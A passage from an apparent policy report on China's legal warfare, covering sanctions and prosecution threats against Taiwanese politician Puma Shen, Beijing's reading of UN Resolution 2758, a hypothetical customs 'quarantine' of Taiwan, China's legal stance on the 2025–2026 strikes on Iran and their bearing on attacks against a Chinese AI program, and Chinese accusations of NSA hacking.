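No warrant or trial had become public by early December 2026. Shen spent the autumn running for mayor of Taipei with the Chongqing case unresolved, according to ABC News' *Meet the rising mayoral candidate in Taiwan who's also sanctioned by China* (2026). He lost a tight race on 28 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026). Four days later, the Taiwan Affairs Office called him a "pawn" of foreign forces. The PLA's English-language site carried Xinhua's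 *Mainland slams Taiwan secessionist Shen Pao-yang for acting as pawn* (2026), which mentions the 2024 sanctions but no new step in the criminal case.

A US congressional commission described the case as a move from administrative sanctions to criminal prosecution, according to Taipei Times' *China escalating use of lawfare against Taiwan* (2026). That description is premature, because Beijing has announced only an investigation.

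The case did not silence Shen or ruin his standing with voters in a city that usually favors the Kuomintang. Its effect on less prominent people is harder to see. Detentions of Taiwanese in China rose sharply in 2025, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute article summarized in Small Wars Journal's *An army of lawyers is advancing. Taiwan is the target* (2026). Someone with a job or relatives on the mainland also has more to lose than a politician who never goes there.

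Travel abroad is also a risk for Shen. Eyck Freymann (2026), in *China's Legal Warfare Against Taiwan*, writes that more than 60 countries have extradition treaties with China that cover political offences. This is doubtful, because many such treaties, including those with France and Spain, rule out extradition for political offences. Interpol's constitution also forbids it to act in political matters, which should block the arrest notice that Chinese state media have called for. These safeguards don't always work. In November 2026 the group IHR Advisors accused the Chinese and Hong Kong authorities of misusing Interpol notices, according to China Digital Times' *国际人权顾问组织：红色通缉令沦为中国跨国镇压工具* (2026). Foreign governments have also deported hundreds of Taiwanese, mostly fraud suspects, to China despite their nationality.

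### From politicians to engineers

*From Political Targets to Technological Security* (2026), published on 10 November by a Stockholm research institute, argues that China's legal pressure is spreading from politicians to people with technical knowledge. It cites two measures that do not single out Taiwan. An ethnic unity law, in force since July 2026, is partly intended to make Taiwanese people identify as Chinese, and calls on companies operating in China to help. New exit and entry rules, in effect since 15 September, let officials examine travellers' private data and stop anyone who might endanger national or technological security from leaving China. Taiwan's government has warned that its technology workers may be at particularly high risk.

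The evidence for this extension is thin so far. The Stockholm analysis found no case linked to the new travel rules, and both of its examples predate them. China reportedly kept the founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving in March while it examined their deal with Meta, and officials allegedly told a second AI firm, MiroMind, not to send its staff abroad. Both cases concern China's wish to keep its own technology and talent. That motive explains the rules at least as well as any plan for Taiwan does, though a Taiwanese chip engineer stopped at Shanghai airport would face the same trouble under either motive.

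The known measures that autumn followed the older, political approach. Besides the verbal attack on Shen, Beijing announced penalties for businesses in October, according to China Daily's *Mainland imposes sanctions on companies tied to Taiwan separatists* (2026).

### What Resolution 2758 decided

Beijing needs an international argument to support its statutes because they do not bind other governments. It relies heavily on Resolution 2758, which the UN General Assembly passed on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution does not mention Taiwan. It restored the rights of the People's Republic, recognized its delegates as China's only lawful representatives at the UN, and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had governed from Taipei since losing the civil war.

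Beijing reads UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 as settling Taiwan's status. In a 2022 white paper, it argued that the resolution decided who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. This argument has some logic, because in 1971 the governments in Beijing and Taipei both said there was one China and that Taiwan belonged to it, so the Assembly had only to choose between them. The United States had proposed seating both, but the Assembly passed 2758 first and never voted on the American plan. Beijing also cites the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies said that Japan should return Taiwan to China. It further cites later legal opinions in which UN lawyers treated Taiwan as a Chinese province.

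Critics reply that choosing a country's delegates does not settle its borders. The Assembly has no general power to award territory, and Japan gave up Taiwan in the 1951 peace treaty without specifying who would receive it. Freymann calls Beijing's reading baseless, and *Lawfare across the Strait* (2026), from the Central European think tank CEIAS, treats it as a reinterpretation. They are right about the text, but UN practice is more favorable to Beijing, which has used its reading to keep Taiwan out of bodies such as the World Health Assembly and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Even so, that practice does not authorize Beijing to use force.

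Many governments support Beijing's position on Taiwan. In a study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Benjamin Herscovitch found that by late 2024, 119 UN members had endorsed Beijing's preferred wording that Taiwan is part of China. Of these, 89 also backed its efforts to achieve unification, many without specifying that those efforts should be peaceful. Only about a dozen states recognize Taipei. Beijing had much less support for its position on the South China Sea award.

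These figures measure support for China's claim to the island, which is not quite the same as support for its reading of the resolution. The US government and several parliaments are among those who openly dispute that reading. In 2024 the Australian Senate and the Dutch and Canadian lower houses passed non-binding motions against it, as did the European Parliament, by 432 votes to 60.

### A blockade run as a customs check

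In a crisis, Beijing could combine its statutes and its reading of the resolution in what strategists call a quarantine. Freymann takes the scenario from a 2021 report by Robert Blackwill and Philip Zelikow for the Council on Foreign Relations. In that scenario, China's customs authority announces that all goods and people entering or leaving Taiwan must first clear customs on the mainland. It might apply the rule only to weapons, or to people convicted under Chinese law, and say that it is looking for smuggled drug ingredients. The coast guard, which Chinese law already allows to use force, punishes a few Taiwanese operators who disobey. Most shipping companies then comply because they cannot afford to lose a ship or its insurance. Beijing can widen the rule later, or never formally announce it and leave the companies to enforce it.

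Calling the operation a customs inspection rather than a blockade matters because customs inspection is police work, while a blockade is an act of war. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. The legal claim would make any foreign escort look like the intruder, as in Beijing's 1958 declaration during the shelling of Kinmen.

The claim has problems even if Taiwan belongs to China. UNCLOS lets a coastal state enforce its customs laws only within 24 nautical miles of its baselines, and a foreign merchant ship farther out is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. In June 1949, during the Chinese civil war, the Nationalist government declared ports in Communist hands closed to foreign ships. Washington refused to accept the closure unless the Nationalists declared and maintained an effective blockade,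 because they did not control the ports. Other governments could give Beijing the same answer about Taiwan's ports.

Beijing has practised parts of the operation separately. Its coast guard boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near Kinmen in February 2024. In December 2025 the PLA held "Justice Mission", its largest blockade exercise around Taiwan in years.

Freymann's main argument is that Beijing does not need to convince international lawyers, only to give foreign ministers "a defensible talking point". He imagines the leaders of a developing country during a quarantine. Beijing tells them that trade and chip supplies will continue, while Washington asks them to risk an economic crisis or a war. If they can say that China is enforcing its own customs law in a province the UN has assigned to it, they have a respectable reason to stay out. On this account, even a bad legal argument can be useful,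 whereas PLA textbooks recommend a higher standard, legal superiority.

This argument seems right that such an excuse would appeal to governments, but it may exaggerate how much they need one. Most stayed out of the dispute over the South China Sea award without much help from Chinese legal arguments, and many would avoid a war over Taiwan just to protect their trade. The legal argument would matter more in countries that might otherwise impose sanctions or open their ports to American forces, where governments have to justify their decisions to a parliament.

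Freymann also thinks a quarantine could give Beijing Taiwan's chip industry intact and without a fight. Control of customs would let China decide where the chips go. But China might not be able to keep the factories running, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and maintenance, which other governments could cut off.

### Answers from Taiwan and its partners

Taiwan's best legal answer comes from trade law. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a status that does not require it to be a state but gives it rights over its own customs border. If China took over that border, one member would be seizing another's customs territory, and Taiwan could bring a case in its own name. This argument directly challenges the customs pretext without raising the question of sovereignty. It cannot settle that question,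 since Hong Kong is also a separate member and is part of China. A case would be slow, China could plead national security, and the organization's appeals body no longer functions.

Taiwan has strengthened its Anti-Infiltration Act and raised the penalties for leaking sensitive technology. Its government wants to go further, but critics worry about reviving military courts and making people disclose their contacts with China, according to CEIAS.

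American law already covers pressure short of an attack. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to keep the capacity to resist "any resort to force or other forms of coercion" against Taiwan, but sets no conditions under which Washington must use it. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. Beijing reacted furiously. If China imposed a quarantine instead, Japanese opponents of intervention could argue that it fell short of a blockade.

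Freymann wants the allies to agree in advance on when customs enforcement becomes coercion, and to have a joint declaration ready for the first day. He also proposes shared rules for encounters with the Chinese coast guard and an American law that would automatically end China's normal trade status if it imposed a quarantine. He says the allies have done almost no coordinated planning. He directs a working group that promotes such planning, and outsiders would not see classified plans, so the gap may be smaller than he thinks. His most practical suggestion is government-backed insurance for ships that keep sailing to Taiwan, because the quarantine works only if shipowners are too worried about their vessels and insurance to ignore it.

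## China's legal response to the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites

The Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is the nearest precedent for preventive force against a rival's AI program. A much larger war followed in 2026. China's statements about the two conflicts are good evidence of which rules it invokes when other states use preventive force, and of how much it will do to back up those rules. The statements were not legal warfare in the PLA's sense, which is meant to support the PLA's own operations, because China fought in neither conflict.

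### Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, hitting nuclear and military sites and killing senior officers and scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping ground-penetrating bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. It also struck Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium and stored enriched material in tunnels, with cruise missiles.

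According to the United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’*, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that day that nobody could yet assess the underground damage at Fordow, Iran's main site for enriching uranium to 60 percent. Earlier that year, American intelligence had judged that Iran could produce weapon-usable uranium within days. But it also thought Iran was at least a year from a missile warhead and had not decided to build one, which would make the bombing preventive force.

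Israel gave its legal reasons before the United States did. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, its UN ambassador, Danon (2025), forwarded a letter from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, who called the Iranian threat imminent and the operation "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Sa'ar also wrote of an "ongoing armed conflict" and cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024. The United States relied on much of this reasoning. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) reported a "necessary and proportionate" strike in collective self-defense of Israel and said that "peaceful measures were exhausted". A state can claim collective self-defense only if the ally it is defending has a right to self-defense, so the American case depended on Israel's.

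Lawyers found problems with that case. Any Iranian attack was still in the future, and some governments, especially in the Global South, reject self-defense even against an imminent attack, as the legal scholar Marko Milanovic explained to Middle East Eye. The "last window" theory, which Britain and Australia have also advanced, is looser than an imminence test because it depends on when the defender will lose its chance to act rather than when the attack will come. Even under that theory, Israel would have had to show that Iran was going to attack, and the Americans thought Iran had not decided to build a nuclear weapon.

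The closest earlier case also counts against Israel. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, and the Security Council, including the United States and China, unanimously condemned the raid. Brian Finucane, who has helped draft American letters of this kind, writes in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the United States said then that the mere capacity to injure another state could not justify force.

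In a petition published on Völkerrechtsblog, international law scholars called Israel's attack an act of aggression and the American strikes illegal. A minority disagrees, including Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie, who wrote *Lawfare*. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law responds to them with arguments based on the text of the UN Charter.

### Beijing's case in June 2025

China's Foreign Ministry was cautious at first. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 13, 2025* (2025), the ministry said it was "deeply concerned" about Israel's attack and opposed violations of Iran's sovereignty, but it did not condemn the attack. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was blunter on 20 June, saying in *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East* (2025) that Israel's actions violated international law and that China "unequivocally condemns this".

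After the American strikes, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used equally strong language. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2025), it strongly condemned the bombing of sites "under the safeguards of the IAEA" and accused the United States of seriously violating the UN Charter. At the Security Council the same day, Fu (2025), in *Remarks on Iran*, said the strikes also violated Iran's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. He added that diplomatic means "have not been exhausted", while Washington wrote the opposite five days later.

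China also blamed the United States for causing the crisis. The 2015 nuclear deal had limited Iran's program in return for sanctions relief, until the United States left it in 2018. At an emergency IAEA meeting on 23 June, China's envoy Li Song called the strikes another blow to diplomacy after that withdrawal and said Washington must bear "historical responsibility", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the IAEA Ambassador Li Song Delivers a Statement* (2025). Fu told the Council the next day that "it is none other than the US that started the Iranian nuclear crisis", as Xinhua (2025) reported. This was partly propaganda, but it has legal weight because self-defense must be necessary, and a government that abandoned a working alternative to force will find it harder to show that it had no other option.

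The argument about safeguarded sites adds little to the UN Charter's general ban on force. IAEA members have passed resolutions against armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations, but these are not binding. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to nuclear power stations but does not mention enrichment plants. Israel could also point out that the IAEA had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The usual reply is that such a breach is a matter for the Security Council and does not give another state the right to attack.

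Fu made a better point when he warned that striking inspected sites "sets a dangerous precedent" for the non-proliferation system (Zhang, 2025, *China at UN urges truce, dialogue on Iran issue*). A government that is bombed despite admitting inspectors has less reason to admit them again.

China, Russia and Pakistan proposed a resolution that Fu described as calling for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire, protection of civilians, respect for international law and negotiation. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the resolution would also have condemned the attacks on Iran's nuclear installations. The sponsors do not seem to have put it to a vote, and Israel and Iran stopped fighting within days.

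In the debate, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone joined China in questioning or rejecting their legality. Sierra Leone's delegate made the most precise objection, saying that the Council had not authorized the strikes and that there had been no clear claim of self-defense against an imminent attack. America's European allies mostly avoided the legal question. Britain stressed that it had taken no part, and France and Denmark urged Iran to negotiate.

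### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel again bombed Iran's nuclear and missile sites. They also attacked its navy and top political leaders, and the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American bases, and moved to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026).

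In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that Washington had reported the previous June. It accused Iran of a "cynical lawfare strategy" for describing every forceful response to Iran as unlawful. China was saying much the same about this response, but Washington did not accuse Beijing of lawfare. Israel sent its own letter the same day, according to Meletis (2026).

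The theory of a continuing conflict mattered more this time because Iran had not attacked either country just before 28 February. Finucane, in Just Security, objects that the theory confuses the rules on how to fight with the rules on when a state may start fighting. He points out that Russia and Ukraine have been in an armed conflict since 2014, and that this does not make Russia's attack lawful. Washington had also announced a ceasefire in June 2025, which makes the February strikes a new resort to force.

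Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, also writing in Just Security, reconstruct the strongest version of Israel's case. In this version, the attack Israel faced in June 2025 had never ended, and Iran's plan to rebuild its programs at sites out of Israel's reach created another "last window". They too think the ceasefire is a problem for this argument. A "last window" is also hard to take literally when it occurs twice in nine months. In a memorandum of 21 April, the US State Department nevertheless maintained that the conflict was ongoing. The Jewish Virtual Library reproduces the memorandum in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

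China's first response was again mild. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Military Strikes Against Iran* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was "highly concerned" but mentioned neither the Charter nor a breach of law. At the Council that day, Fu (2026), in *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East*, said that the two countries had "brazenly launched" their strikes and called it "shocking" that they had done so during negotiations. He condemned the use of force in international relations only in general terms.

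On 11 March Fu directly accused the United States and Israel of acting without Council authorization and in the middle of talks, in clear violation of the Charter, and said that the war "lacks justification and legitimacy", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy urges US, Israel to cease military operations against Iran* (2026). By 7 April Fu (2026) was calling the strikes "illegal military actions" in *Explanation of Vote*.

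China based its position on the Charter and Iran's sovereignty in both 2025 and 2026, but its supporting arguments changed. Safeguarded nuclear sites had been central in June 2025, but Fu did not mention them in his speeches of 28 February and 7 April 2026, probably because the attackers were now bombing so much else. He relied instead on the lack of authorization and the interrupted talks. China also criticized Iran, which it had not needed to do in June 2025. Fu said that it "does not go along with" Iran's attacks on Gulf states or its blockade of the strait. China trades heavily with the Gulf states, and it would have been inconsistent to defend Iran's sovereignty but not Kuwait's.

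Fu did not discuss Article 51 in his speeches of 20 and 22 June 2025 or of 28 February and 7 April 2026, although the attackers based their whole case on it. Self-defense needs no authorization from the Security Council, so objecting that the Council gave none does not answer the claim. In a 2025 letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran did answer it, calling the claim of collective self-defense "legally unfounded". China had no duty to do the same because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, the state that uses force must justify it. Beijing may also have wanted to avoid committing itself to a strict reading of self-defense that others could later cite against it, but that is a guess.

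### Votes, bases and mediation

The table shows four of the drafts on Iran and the war that the Council voted on between September 2025 and April 2026. The first would have given diplomacy more time by extending Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) lists the result of that vote and of one a week earlier, when another draft on the deal failed by the same count. The China-MENA Newsletter's *China's Veto in the UNSC* gives the count for the vote of 7 April.

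| Date | Draft | For, against, abstaining | China's vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Russia and China: extend Resolution 2231 | 4, 9, 2 | For | Failed |
| 11 March 2026 | Gulf states and Jordan: condemn Iran's attacks on them | 13, 0, 2 | Abstained | Adopted |
| 11 March 2026 | Russia: all parties to stop fighting | 4, 2, 9 | For | Failed |
| 7 April 2026 | Bahrain: protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11, 2, 2 | Against | Vetoed |

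Judged by votes, China's legal argument did the attackers very little harm. The only one of these drafts to pass, Resolution 2817, condemned Iran without mentioning the American and Israeli strikes, and 136 states co-sponsored it. The Gulf states had a strong legal complaint, since Iran was firing at countries that said they had no part in the war. Russia's draft did not name any country and contained only modest demands, but it still got only four votes. According to Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, Latvia's ambassador said she agreed with the values in the draft but could not support a text from a country that violates those principles every day. China's defence of the Charter has a milder form of the same credibility problem, because China has never condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

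In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton argue that the United States and Israel never asked the UN Security Council to approve the war because they knew they could not get the required nine votes, even without a veto. Many Western governments still avoided condemning them, which Dannenbaum and Hamilton attribute to fear of the American president or hope for a good result, rather than any wish to change the law.

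According to Finucane, Spain and, at least at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Several European leaders also refused to join in. This loss of military help is the clearest practical effect of the legal argument in either war, but there is no sign that China caused it. Spain and Britain have their own lawyers, so it seems unlikely that they learned anything new about the Charter from Fu's speeches.

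On 7 April China went beyond statements and vetoed Bahrain's draft Security Council resolution on the strait. The first draft would have let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, which France, Russia and China opposed, PBS reported. Bahrain then removed the authorization of force, but China vetoed the weaker text anyway. Fu said that the Council must not provide a "legal veneer for unauthorized military operations" and cited Libya. In 2011 China had abstained on a resolution to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's campaign under it ended with the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi. China's fear was reasonable, given President Trump's threats against Iran at the time. But the veto only withheld the Council's endorsement, and by early July France and Britain were leading a "defensive" naval mission for the strait without it.

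Chinese media presented the veto at home and abroad as a defence of law. Two days after the veto, the state broadcaster CGTN published a commentary by Kong (2026), a vice dean of international law at a Beijing university. According to China Daily (2026), Fu claimed on 16 April that the veto had created "favorable conditions" for the ceasefire. Little supports this claim except that the truce came within days of the vote. Using a jurist and a broadcaster to explain a vote resembles what PLA textbooks recommend, but most foreign ministries would do the same, and this record does not mention the PLA.

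Mediation probably did more than China's legal arguments to end the war. Courtney Fung and Andrea Ghiselli wrote for the Lowy Institute that they had heard credible accounts of China coordinating with both Tehran and Washington before Pakistan brokered the ceasefire. China also had its own reasons for wanting the war to end, since a global recession would have hurt its exports and the fighting had already delayed a visit by Trump.

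China gave Iran votes, a veto and some mediation, but no protection. Its objections in June 2025 did not stop a bigger attack eight months later, and the April truce held only partly. The United States and Iran exchanged strikes again in late June 2026 and agreed to stop on the 28th, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets*. At the Council meeting that followed, China's delegate said that "neither force nor might can resolve problems". The diplomatic record cannot establish whether Beijing also supplied Iran with arms or parts.

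### Where a Chinese AI program differs

Iran had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb, and the IAEA inspects plants, measures enrichment and reports its findings. Israel could therefore cite an official finding of non-compliance, issued the day before it attacked. No treaty prohibits China from developing advanced AI, and no agency inspects its data centers, so an attacker could cite only its own intelligence. China could not repeat its complaint about attacks on safeguarded sites, because no AI site is under safeguards, and it would have to rely on the UN Charter and its own sovereignty.

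Israel and the United States could also argue that the strikes were part of an ongoing armed conflict with Iran. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, and militias it supports had attacked American troops more than a hundred times. The argument is weak even with that record, and it would be hard for anyone to use against China, because the United States and China have no comparable history of attacks. How the law of self-defense might apply to a dangerous AI system is a separate question.

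Iran had to rely on Russia and China to block Security Council resolutions it opposed. China has its own veto, so the Council could never authorize force against its AI program or pass anything like Resolution 2817 against it. The United States also has a veto, so China could not get the Council to condemn an American attack. Each side would have to seek support in the General Assembly, where there is no veto, or from individual governments. China would start with more supporters than Iran had. But Resolution 2817 had 136 co-sponsors, which suggests that China could lose that support if it retaliated against countries that host American bases.

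The biggest difference between Iran and China is military. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and in June 2025 it answered the American bombing by firing missiles at a base in Qatar after giving warning. A government planning to bomb a Chinese data center could not count on so mild a reply. China's nuclear arsenal would protect its AI program far better than any legal argument, at least against open attack. A government that still wanted to stop the program would have good reason to prefer deniable sabotage. It would then send no Article 51 letter for Beijing to contest, and China would first have to prove who was responsible.

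## China's public accusations of American hacking

Deniable sabotage of an AI program would more likely come through a computer network than by missile. Since 2022, China has had some practice in publicly blaming a foreign government for cyber operations. It has mostly accused the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States. The accusers in three prominent cases were a virus-response center, a city police force and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. None of them belongs to the PLA, but their accusations resemble what PLA writers call a legal strike.

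### The university in Xi'an

In June 2022 the authorities in Xi'an said they were investigating a suspected foreign intrusion into the network of Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aviation and defense research. In September the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. Their report accused the unit of taking control of tens of thousands of network devices and stealing more than 140 gigabytes of valuable data, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). The university had said in June that no key data had leaked so far, so the 140 gigabytes probably include data from other Chinese targets. A second report later that month accused the unit of breaking into China's telecommunications infrastructure, according to Caixin Global (2022).

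China Daily's *Cyberattack on Xi'an university traced to NSA in US* reported that the investigators said they had identified thirteen Americans who took part, along with 60 contracts and 170 electronic documents. They also named Robert Joyce as the unit's head at the time, which proves little because his job was public knowledge. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* lists the technical grounds: internet addresses, the timing of the activity, keyboard input, a human error and the tools. Someone who wanted to frame the NSA could fake working hours and keyboard settings fairly easily. An operator's mistake is better evidence because it is seldom deliberate.

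The hacking tools drew the most doubt, because one had leaked and anyone could have used it afterward. CFR's *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University*, an entry in the American think tank's database of cyber incidents, notes that this tool was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier.

Accounts of the report also differ on who received foreign help. Hong Kong Free Press wrote that groups in Europe and South Asia had helped the NSA, whereas China Daily wrote that partners there had helped the Chinese investigators. China Daily's version makes more sense. Foreign help would make the accusation more credible, but only if the partners vouched for it themselves.

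Beijing treated the intrusion as a crime under Chinese law and also complained to the American embassy. The NSA did not immediately respond to reporters. *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*, an article from the American cybersecurity news site The Record, notes that the US Justice Department regards the school as a military university. Many governments would therefore see it as a legitimate target for spying. No treaty generally forbids peacetime espionage, although states punish the spies they catch.

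### Wanted notices from Harbin

On 15 April 2025, police in the northeastern city of Harbin offered a reward for Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson, who they said worked for the same NSA unit. The police accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February, and on Chinese companies including Huawei (Yuan, 2025, *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*). The Games systems handled registration, travel and competition entries, and stored personal data about the people involved. The police also thought the attackers had probably used AI (Cui, 2025, *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*).

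The police did not explain how they had obtained the names (Associated Press, 2025), which is the main weakness in the accusation. CVERC had counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems, but such totals usually consist mostly of automated probes and don't identify three individuals. The claim about Huawei is more plausible, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had already described an NSA operation inside the company's network.

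A wanted notice is based on domestic criminal law, and breaking into certain computer systems has been a crime in China since 1997. The Harbin police were also copying an American practice. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and the FBI put their faces on wanted posters. But the Justice Department published an indictment that described victims, dates and methods, which gave outsiders much more to examine than the Harbin notice did.

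Both governments face the same legal difficulty. The more firmly they tie a hacker to a foreign government, the stronger the hacker's argument that the hacking was an official act, which should be handled through diplomacy and not in a criminal court. States disagree over how far immunity for official acts protects spies.

The notice can restrict travel even without a trial. Anyone it names correctly would be unwise to visit China or a country that might hand them over, much as the Chongqing investigation limits Puma Shen's travel. *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* (Chen, Master and Lee) reports that Beijing also raised the matter with Washington. The NSA does not appear to have confirmed that it employs any of the three. DW's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025) notes that the accusation came during an escalating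 trade war. That timing may help explain the publicity, but it does not show whether the attacks took place.

### The National Time Service Center

The third accusation was more serious because it included preparation for sabotage. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an. The center generates China's standard time, which banks, power grids, telephone networks and the military use to synchronize their systems.

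The ministry's post contained no evidence, as Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) pointed out. But China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical analysis the same day, and The Record corrected an earlier version of its article that had overlooked it. CNCERT's analysis describes an operation in three stages:

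- From March 2022 the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on more than ten staff members, taking contacts, messages, photographs and location data.
- From April 2023 it used login details stolen from the phones to enter a computer at the center, several times in the early hours of the morning in Beijing.
- Between August 2023 and June 2024 it installed a new set of tools on internal systems and tried to attack the ground-based timing system, a backup for satellite timing.

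CNCERT did not name the phone brand, but it mentioned Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian company Kaspersky exposed in June 2023. The account is specific enough for specialists to judge whether the operation was technically possible, but it is harder to establish whether the NSA carried it out.

The NSA gave its usual reply, that it does not confirm or deny allegations about its operations. CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack* adds that the ministry did not say when it discovered the intrusion or when it removed the attackers. The ministry made its accusation public about sixteen months after the last activity it described.

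The ministry accused the United States of trampling on international norms for cyberspace. The Record doubts that the operation, as described, would breach the norms UN members have agreed to. Those norms are not binding, and the timing service has military uses. The site also notes that neither China's allies nor private security firms had supported the claim. Two months earlier, by contrast, agencies from more than a dozen countries had jointly blamed three Chinese companies for spying on critical infrastructure. Although those agencies put their own names to the findings, their agreement is weaker corroboration than their number suggests because they work closely with Washington.

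The most serious part of the ministry's case had the least evidence. The ministry warned of power cuts, financial disruption and failed communications but reported no such damage. To show that the NSA meant to sabotage the system rather than study it, China would need evidence of intent, such as code that could only be used to disrupt the time signal.

### Sovereignty and the law on force

China set out its legal position on cyberspace in late 2021. The CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia, collected the main passages in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. Some come from the Chinese government's *China’s Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which treats sovereignty as a legally binding rule online. Under this rule, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by entering networks in that state's territory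 without authorization, damaging infrastructure there, or undermining that state's exclusive rights.

This rule is strict because entry alone can be unlawful. Britain, by contrast, does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate prohibition in cyberspace, so it considers an intrusion unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the one against coercive intervention. On China's reading, the NSA violated Chinese sovereignty if it entered the university's network, whether or not the university did military work. The Record's point about legitimate targets therefore does not rebut the Chinese claim, though it explains why few other governments objected.

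China's own spying would break the same rule. Beijing avoids the contradiction by denying that it hacks anyone, which works only as long as the denials are believable. The United States, by contrast, acknowledges that it has intelligence agencies and regulates them by statute.

China also holds that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for harmful cyber operations. This rule became relevant in August 2025, when a Chinese industry association said that the United States had attacked China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). Hackers routinely send their traffic through other people's machines, and under China's rule those four countries would be at fault only if they knew their territory was being used this way.

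China's position on armed force is more guarded. China accepts that the UN Charter's ban on force applies in cyberspace, but it asks states to handle the law of armed conflict, and the rules on when a state may resort to force, "with prudence", so that cyberspace does not become a battlefield. It would rather negotiate new treaties. The disagreement contributed to the failure of a UN expert group in 2017, when Cuba openly opposed text on self-defense and the law of war, and Russia and China reportedly took the same side. One reason is the fear, voiced by the Chinese commentator whom White quotes, that agreed rules would license American strikes.

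This caution would make it harder for China to call a cyber operation an armed attack. It would have to attribute the operation to a state and show that it was a use of force and, under the Nicaragua judgment, one of the gravest kind. Governments that have addressed what counts as a use of force usually ask whether the effects resemble those of conventional weapons. Copying a university's files would not qualify, but shutting down a timing system could if it made trains crash or hospitals lose power. Governments disagree about operations that wipe data or disable computers without hurting anyone. China's 2021 position gives no threshold for such cases, so a Chinese government that wanted to answer one with force would have to set its own, after years of urging others to be careful with this part of the law.

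If China argued that dormant malware in its power grid justified self-defense, the United States could later make the same argument about Chinese malware in an American grid.

Beijing could still claim self-defense under this position, because "prudence" does not exclude such a claim and a policy paper does not take away a state's rights under Article 51. It could argue that a sufficiently destructive operation met even a cautious standard. For a less destructive operation, it can more easily argue that the intruder violated its sovereignty, which would entitle it to demand compensation and an end to the operation, and perhaps to take countermeasures short of force. In its statements on the time center that reporters quoted, the ministry spoke of cyberattacks and sabotage but did not claim an armed attack.

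### Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure

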